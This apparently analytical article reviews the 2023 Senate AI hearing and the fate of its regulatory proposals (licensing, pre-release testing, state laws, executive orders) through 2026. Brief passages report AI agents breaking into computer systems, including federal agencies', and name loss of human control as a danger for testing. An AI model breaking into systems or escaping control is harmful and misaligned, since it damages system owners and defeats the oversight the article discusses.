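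Courts would also face the problem of expertise that Blumenthal raised. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, argues that judges and state governments lack the technical knowledge to apply AI liability consistently. A LawAI blog post replies that he understates the limits of federal regulation and the particular advantages of liability.

### The pause letter

Fortune (2023) called Marcus one of the experts who had asked AI companies to pause. Hawley brought up the pause near the end of the hearing. He described the open letter as a call by about 1,000 technology leaders, "everybody from Andrew Yang to Elon Musk", to halt all AI development for six months.

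Marcus corrected him, saying that about 27,000 people had signed the letter and that it covered only systems like GPT-5. He said the letter supported or left alone all other research and called for more work on trustworthy AI. He then backed away from even that limited pause, saying he had taken the letter only "spiritually" and would hold back deployment instead.

Altman said the letter calling for a pause framed the issue wrongly. He said OpenAI had waited more than six months to release GPT-4 after training it, was not training GPT-5, and had no plans to start in the next six months. He asked whether everyone would pause for another six months when the first pause ended, or come up with rules then. He preferred audits and safety standards that a model would have to meet before training. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical.

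Blumenthal worried about foreign rivals. "The world won't wait," he said, comparing a complete stop to sticking one's head in the sand. Booker objected that no body existed that could enforce a pause, and said "nobody's pausing." Marcus said he agreed, and that he had signed the pause letter to draw attention to the problems and shift effort toward safer AI.

Marcus's distinction between research and mass deployment is a good reply to Blumenthal, because American laboratories could have kept working at full speed while a product waited for review. But Altman told Hawley that a company might one day worry about creating something dangerous during training, before any release. A rule that applies only to deployment would not address that danger, and on this point Altman was asking for an earlier check than Marcus was.

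### Reception outside the Senate

The Decoder's *An unlikely alliance* presented Marcus and Altman as a critic and an executive who had ended up on the same side. Altman got most of the attention. TechCrunch noted that the senators focused mostly on him, and CNBC's long article on expert reactions did not mention Marcus.

The day after the hearing, Brookings' *Senate hearing highlights AI harms and need for tougher regulation* (2023) gave a favorable account of it. The article called it surprising how many members of both parties wanted tougher rules, and suggested it might be time for a new agency. It said that separate rules for sectors such as health, finance and education would produce a "Tower of Babel."

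Brookings credited Marcus with supporting "nutrition labels" for AI, an idea that came from Senator Blumenthal. Blumenthal had asked about independent laboratories that would publish scorecards on a system's accuracy and its ingredients, meaning its training data. Marcus strongly favored the idea but warned that such labels would be hard to do properly unless companies disclosed what had gone into their systems.

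Will Oremus of The Washington Post identified that demand for disclosure as a real difference between Marcus and Altman. In On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, he said Altman had sidestepped it. Altman had called the labels a great idea but spoke only about publishing test results. Oremus thought the hearing had let Altman strike a "hero pose" as the man who builds a dangerous technology and also offers to save everyone from it. Oremus went too far in saying that Altman opposed liability for harmful answers, since Altman had told Graham there should be "clear responsibility by the companies."

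#### Open-source developers and smaller companies

People who build or share AI outside the largest companies had the most to lose from licensing. Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI, told The Verge that regulation "invariably favours incumbents and can stifle innovation." Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which shares open models, compared a license to train a model to a license to write code. He predicted it would concentrate power and slow progress on fairness and transparency. Axios' *AI leaders* (2023) reported similar fears that early rules would entrench OpenAI, Microsoft and Google.

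Both men had a commercial interest in saying so, but Delangue's argument is serious. Outsiders can examine an open model in ways they can't examine GPT-4, so a license that only rich companies could get might reduce the independent scrutiny that Marcus wanted.

The objection to licensing applies more to Altman's plan than to Marcus's, because Marcus never asked for a license to train. He told TechCrunch that the right answer probably included "a fair degree of open source", with some limits on its use and deployment. Yet he also called Meta's decision to release its LLaMA language model "a little bit careless." An open model could reach 100 million people through hundreds of other companies' products, and it is hard to see who would then write the safety case, since a volunteer project could hardly afford to.

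Mitchell suggested a license for individual developers who train models above some threshold, similar to licenses in other professions. That would be cheaper for a small company than a full review, but it certifies only the developer, who can still release a bad product.

#### AI ethics researchers

Researchers who study discrimination and other present harms objected mainly to the senators' closeness to AI executives. Altman had dined with dozens of House members the night before he testified. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, told CNBC that some of the praise for him sounded like "celebrity worship." Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, said that offering to put an executive in charge of his own regulator was "not an accountability posture."

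The critics' best argument was that lawmakers who first learn about AI from an executive also learn which problems to worry about and which solutions sound reasonable. Mitchell said Congress could have chosen to ask the companies last. Safiya Umoja Noble, a professor at UCLA, wanted community organizations and people already harmed by technology to be included. Meredith Broussard of New York University said a public request for regulation proved little, because Facebook had made such requests for years and then lobbied for the opposite.

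Marcus was an independent witness, and his June essay made much the same complaint about executives and photo opportunities. But the other two witnesses came from industry, and at the hearing he had asked for more scientists, a narrower group than Noble had in mind.

West also feared that licensing would become a "superficial checkbox exercise", after which companies would carry on as usual. Marcus's proposed review might avoid that if examiners could actually refuse a release. She accused industry figures of postponing accountability by talking about AGI. That is a fair criticism of Altman, who wanted licenses only for later systems, but it doesn't apply to Marcus, who wanted outside checks on products already in use.

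Oremus said the hearing focused more on speculative harms than on present ones, and The Verge complained that nobody had mentioned AI-driven surveillance. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript mostly contradicts Oremus. The senators spent far more time on elections, copyright, jobs, privacy and children than on machines escaping human control, and Ossoff asked about police who might seek a warrant because a model had predicted a crime. Toward the end, Marcus said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk."

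On AI safety forums, where people worry most about AI causing human extinction, some participants complained instead that Altman had not corrected Blumenthal for treating Altman's old warning about extinction as a point about jobs. They were happier that nobody had objected to testing the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

#### The dispute over the technology

Marcus also had opponents who thought he was wrong about AI itself. The best known was Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who had debated him in public in 2017. Marcus told TechCrunch that LeCun saw "no possible harm" in people using large language models, though this probably oversimplifies LeCun's view.

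Altman gave the senators a more careful version of the case against Marcus. He said that the models were becoming more accurate, and that users had a fairly good sense of where mistakes were likely and checked the answers. A tool that often makes mistakes can still be very useful to someone who knows that it does. But Altman weakened his argument by adding that people might stop checking as the models improved. Checking by users also does little to protect the law professor in Marcus's example, who never used the chatbot that accused him.

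Some participants on the safety forums were harsher. They thought Marcus had a poor record of predicting what AI could do and wondered how he had become a leading advocate of AI safety. Others found his specific proposals sound but thought he had offered too little contrast with Altman.

Marcus distinguished how close AI is to AGI from how much damage current AI can do, two questions his critics often treated as one. He told TechCrunch that current AI would not "annihilate all humans" but was a serious threat to democracy. A person can be wrong about the first question and still be right about the second. If he underestimated how fast the models would improve, some of his complaints about their errors would be less convincing, but there would be more reason to check a powerful system before release.

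## What became of the proposals?

By December 2026 the United States still had no national AI agency, no AI license, and no federal law requiring outside experts to examine a model before its release. Federal officials were testing some models before release, but participation was officially voluntary for the companies. In September, three senators were drafting a bill that would let the government stop a release.

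### From a one-page framework to a bill

Senators Bennet and Welch reintroduced their bill for a digital commission two days after the hearing. In June 2023, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a short bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230, an issue Hawley had told Marcus would be easy for Congress to settle. Hawley asked the Senate that December to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz of Texas objected and it failed.

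Hawley and Blumenthal published their main response to the hearing, a one-page framework for an AI law, in September 2023. Under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies that developed advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a company would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents. The body could also audit applicants.

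The framework included the new oversight body and pre-release testing that Marcus and Altman had both asked for, the special rules for high-risk uses that Montgomery had wanted, and the private right of action that Hawley had wanted. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff addressed Hawley's worry about regulatory capture. The framework also gave GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a license, whereas Altman had said licensing was not for current models. But it left out the central part of Marcus's plan, a panel of scientists who would decide whether a system's benefits outweighed its harms. A company would instead have to show that it had the right programs.

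President Biden acted before Congress. His October 2023 executive order required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations, more than any known model had used at the time, and to share their safety test results. The Commerce Department set up an institute to test models, and in August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to new models before release. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the institute continued as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

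In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy for models above the same 10^26 threshold. A developer that released such a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. The program would test for dangers such as loss of human control and use by hostile countries, but a model would not have to meet any set standard to be released. The department would use the results to propose permanent rules to Congress, possibly including licensing. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz now chaired, and had not become law by December 2026.

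This was much narrower than what Marcus had asked for. The senators had chosen computing power, the measure that Altman called easiest in 2023, though by then Altman had turned against mandatory review. A chatbot that gave bad medical advice to 100 million people would fall outside the program if its developer had used little enough computing power to train it.

### Altman's change of position

Altman moved away from licensing in stages. In May 2024 he told the *All-In* podcast that he still favored an agency for the most powerful models because a detailed law would be out of date within a year. He added that overreach made him nervous. That August, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. It argued that such rules involved national security and belonged with the federal government.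 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for federal preemption of state AI laws and a voluntary partnership between AI companies and the government. It argued that hundreds of state bills could slow American developers while Chinese developers caught up.

Altman returned to the Senate on May 8, 2025, for a hearing of Cruz's committee on "Winning the AI Race." Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that Altman called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous" for the industry. When a senator asked about a more modest proposal, that the National Institute of Standards and Technology set AI standards, Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down."

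Altman's reasons were mostly about keeping the industry in America. He described staying up at night in his parents' attic in St. Louis during the internet boom, learning to program, and said this led directly to OpenAI. He thought policy should let that happen again. He also told the senators that more than 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. Marcus had wanted somebody's "eyeballs" on any system reaching 100 million.

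Altman's position in May 2025 was a reversal. In 2023 he had told Kennedy that models should pass specific tests before release. Even if he had only ever wanted licenses for future models, OpenAI had since released several models more capable than GPT-4, and he did not say that the time for licenses was getting closer.

In June 2026 Altman took a position between the two. During a week of meetings in Washington, he asked lawmakers to reject any requirement for federal approval before a launch, to spend more on testing at the Commerce Department, and to hire scientists who knew about cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*). This would address Blumenthal's earlier complaint that regulators lack money and expertise. But if those scientists found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, they could only advise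 the company not to release the model, whereas the agency Altman described in 2023 could have revoked the license.

Altman's tone changed again that September, when Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, resigned with a public warning that the companies were gambling with human lives. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that within days Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Elon Musk all said AI development needed to slow down. At a New York City Council hearing on October 5, Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said companies should not train a model without "an extremely strong case" that they can keep it under human control. That sounds like a safety case, but it would come before training, whereas Marcus proposed one before release. Dwyer did not say who outside the company would judge it.

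### Marcus's second thoughts about Altman

In 2023 Marcus had vouched for Altman's sincerity. He retracted this in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* (Marcus, 2025), published on the second anniversary of Altman's first Senate appearance and eight days after his second, writing, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have." He now thought Altman was very good at reading a room and telling people what they wanted to hear. He supported this with several factual accusations, some of which hold up better than others.

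Altman told Senator Kennedy that he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. Marcus correctly objected that Altman held an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the startup investor he used to run. OpenAI's website later acknowledged the interest, which came from a small investment by a Y Combinator fund. Marcus also complained that Altman had not mentioned owning the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in other companies. Altman was its legal owner until 2024, when he gave up control, but OpenAI said the arrangement was temporary and that he had no financial interest in the fund. Both omissions made Altman look more detached from the business than he was, though neither suggests that he stood to make a fortune from what he told the senators.

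More importantly, Marcus wrote that OpenAI was lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI Act while Altman was calling for regulation in Washington. Documents that TIME published in June 2023 show that OpenAI did lobby for lighter rules, but in 2022, months before the hearing. The company had argued that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself and that only some uses of it were. That position is close to what Montgomery told the Senate and hard to reconcile with Altman's proposal to license models by capability. Marcus was also right that Altman had threatened to leave Europe. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI would stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the law. He withdrew the remark two days later.

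The lobbying is better evidence for Marcus's suspicion than the equity is, because OpenAI was resisting strict rules in private before Altman asked for them in public. It does not prove that Altman was insincere, since he could have wanted strict rules for future systems and light ones for current products, which is roughly what he told Hirono. Marcus went too far in writing that Altman was doing "everything he can" to stop meaningful regulation, since Altman had just said that standards could be helpful.

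Marcus was more pessimistic about Washington as a whole. The night before he testified, he had almost wept as he walked past the Capitol, and at the hearing he had found nearly every senator in agreement about the need to act. Two years later, he wrote that officials were playing down the risks and that "almost none of what was discussed that day has come to fruition." This was partly due to a change of power. At the May 2025 hearing, Cruz attacked Biden's executive order for laying the groundwork for audits and risk assessments, and mocked the idea that engineers needed official guidance on best practices. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, pointed out that it had approved seven bills the year before, including some on AI standards, and that all of them had stalled.

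### The return of the "FDA for AI"

Marcus continued to call for a review like the FDA's. GeekWire reported that he told a Seattle audience in 2024 he wanted such a process for new forms of AI with considerable risks, and that he also suggested the Federal Aviation Administration as a model. In 2026 the Trump administration took up part of the idea but rejected the name.

Shortly before Altman's June visit, Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government their models for testing for up to 30 days before full release. Stanciuc notes that the process was voluntary. Within weeks, however, the government forced Anthropic to pull the latest version of its Mythos model and paused the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The Financial Times called this an "unprecedented intervention", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

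The adviser in that headline was Sriram Krishnan, who was about to leave the White House. "There will not be an FDA for AI," he told the Financial Times in July. He said a central agency would slow AI down because companies would need "a team of lawyers" for every release. That cost is real and would fall hardest on small companies. But Anthropic and OpenAI had just learned that the government could hold up a model without such an agency. The FDA at least tells drug companies in advance what evidence it wants. At the end of July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that companies still did not know how the review would work, which models counted as frontier models (the most capable ones), or whether the review was truly voluntary.

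Congress was considering two different approaches. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a framework that would write existing federal AI programs into law and allow preemption of state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The framework, which relies on existing bodies and overrides the states, is close to what IBM recommended in 2023.

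The Senate draft went much further. It would impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which is based on Reuters reporting. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would cover only the most advanced models and would override state AI laws.

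The three senators running the talks were Cruz, Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. In 2025 Cruz had warned that even supposedly harmless regulation would choke innovation, but he was now working on a bill that could stop a product from reaching the market. He said he was concerned with biological and nuclear threats. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models.

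A power to block releases would do much of what a license does, but the government would have to act to stop a release, so a slow or understaffed agency would let the product through. Under Marcus's plan, the same agency would delay the company, which had to persuade the examiners first. The draft would also not cover the everyday harms that made up much of his testimony, such as false accusations and bad medical advice. By mid-September the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests.

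President Trump rejected calls for more oversight on September 14, PBS News' *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls to rein in* (2026) reported. At the end of the month he signed an agreement on voluntary steps that, in Izaguirre's account, largely allows the companies to police themselves. Izaguirre also notes that Trump had dismissed fears about AI as a "hoax." A bill that let the government block new models would need his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

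### States, cities and international bodies

With Congress stuck, states passed the first American laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, release a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, and report serious incidents to the state. The published documents resemble a safety case, but no outside expert can reject them. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also requires safety plans and incident reports, and sets up a state office to oversee them from 2027.

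In May 2025, when House Republicans wanted to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, Marcus called the states "probably our last hope". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that plan from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A commentary Marcus wrote with Jeffrey Sonnenfeld and Stephen Henriques in May 2026 was less hopeful about AI lawmaking. According to its headline, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, the country had 1,200 AI bills and "no good test" for them.

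New York City was considering something closer to Marcus's original request. The Council had 10 AI bills before it at the October hearing (Stan, 2026, *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*), and Izaguirre writes that one proposal would require third-party approval for AI systems in the city. The hearing followed a series of break-ins by AI agents into computer systems, including those of several federal agencies (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). A city can control which systems its own departments buy, but it would struggle to stop residents from using a chatbot that runs on distant computers.

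Abroad, the United Nations General Assembly voted in August 2025 to create a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments. The panel can assess evidence but has no authority over companies. Several governments have also linked their AI safety institutes in a network that compares testing methods. This helps with the coordination Marcus wanted, since it could spare companies from repeating the same tests, but membership is voluntary and the network cannot enforce anything.

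| Marcus's request | What exists | What is voluntary | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predeployment review | No general federal requirement; California makes large developers publish their own risk assessments | Federal testing for up to 30 days before release | The Hawley-Blumenthal testing program; the Senate power to block; third-party approval in New York City |
| National AI agency | None; a Commerce Department center tests models, and New York is setting up a state office | Companies' cooperation with the Commerce Department center | The oversight body in the 2023 framework; the regulator in the Sanders-Casar bill |
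| Licensing | None | None | Licenses in the 2023 framework |
| Independent audits | No federal requirement | Outside testing that companies arrange themselves | Audits of license applicants in the 2023 framework |
| International body | A UN scientific panel without power over companies | The network of AI safety institutes | The international agreements sought by the Sanders-Casar bill |

### Marcus in autumn 2026

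On September 3, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would create a federal AI regulator to review models. The bill also went far beyond anything Marcus had asked for. It would ban superintelligence, defined partly as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and pause all advanced AI development until the regulator was running and had clear rules.

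Marcus opposed the bill the same day. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the country certainly needed an AI agency, as he had told the senators three years earlier. But he argued that a permanent, unilateral ban on research into superhuman AI was too broad and would leave the United States behind. He thought the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure whether a machine has reached human level, and that authoritarians could exploit the vague rules. He also complained that the bill neglected current dangers in favor of hypothetical ones.

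His point about measurement is strong. A model may beat most people at mathematics and still fail at simple office work, so a regulator could argue for years over whether it "matches" humans. Calling the ban "unilateral" is less fair. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, though the American ban would not depend on other countries signing.

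Marcus wrote that the country might need a temporary pause, perhaps lasting several years, until people had better ideas about regulation and about making AI systems do what their developers intend. He quoted a proposal by the physicist Anthony Aguirre as a better model for the bill. Aguirre would allow work on narrow tools and less capable systems to continue, but developers could build more powerful general systems only after showing "a capable independent authority" that they could control them.

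Aguirre's rule is stricter than Marcus's 2023 plan, which did not restrict research. It would apply before a company built the most powerful systems, so it would cover the danger during training that Altman had raised with Hawley. It would also be harder to apply, because examiners would have to judge a system that did not yet exist.

Marcus was more consistent about who should do the checking. On September 29, the day technology executives met Trump at the White House, Marcus argued that self-regulation was not enough (PBS News, *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). In an interview a week later, he said the White House's safety frameworks were also insufficient and warned that AI would cost lives (Moriarty, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*, 2026).
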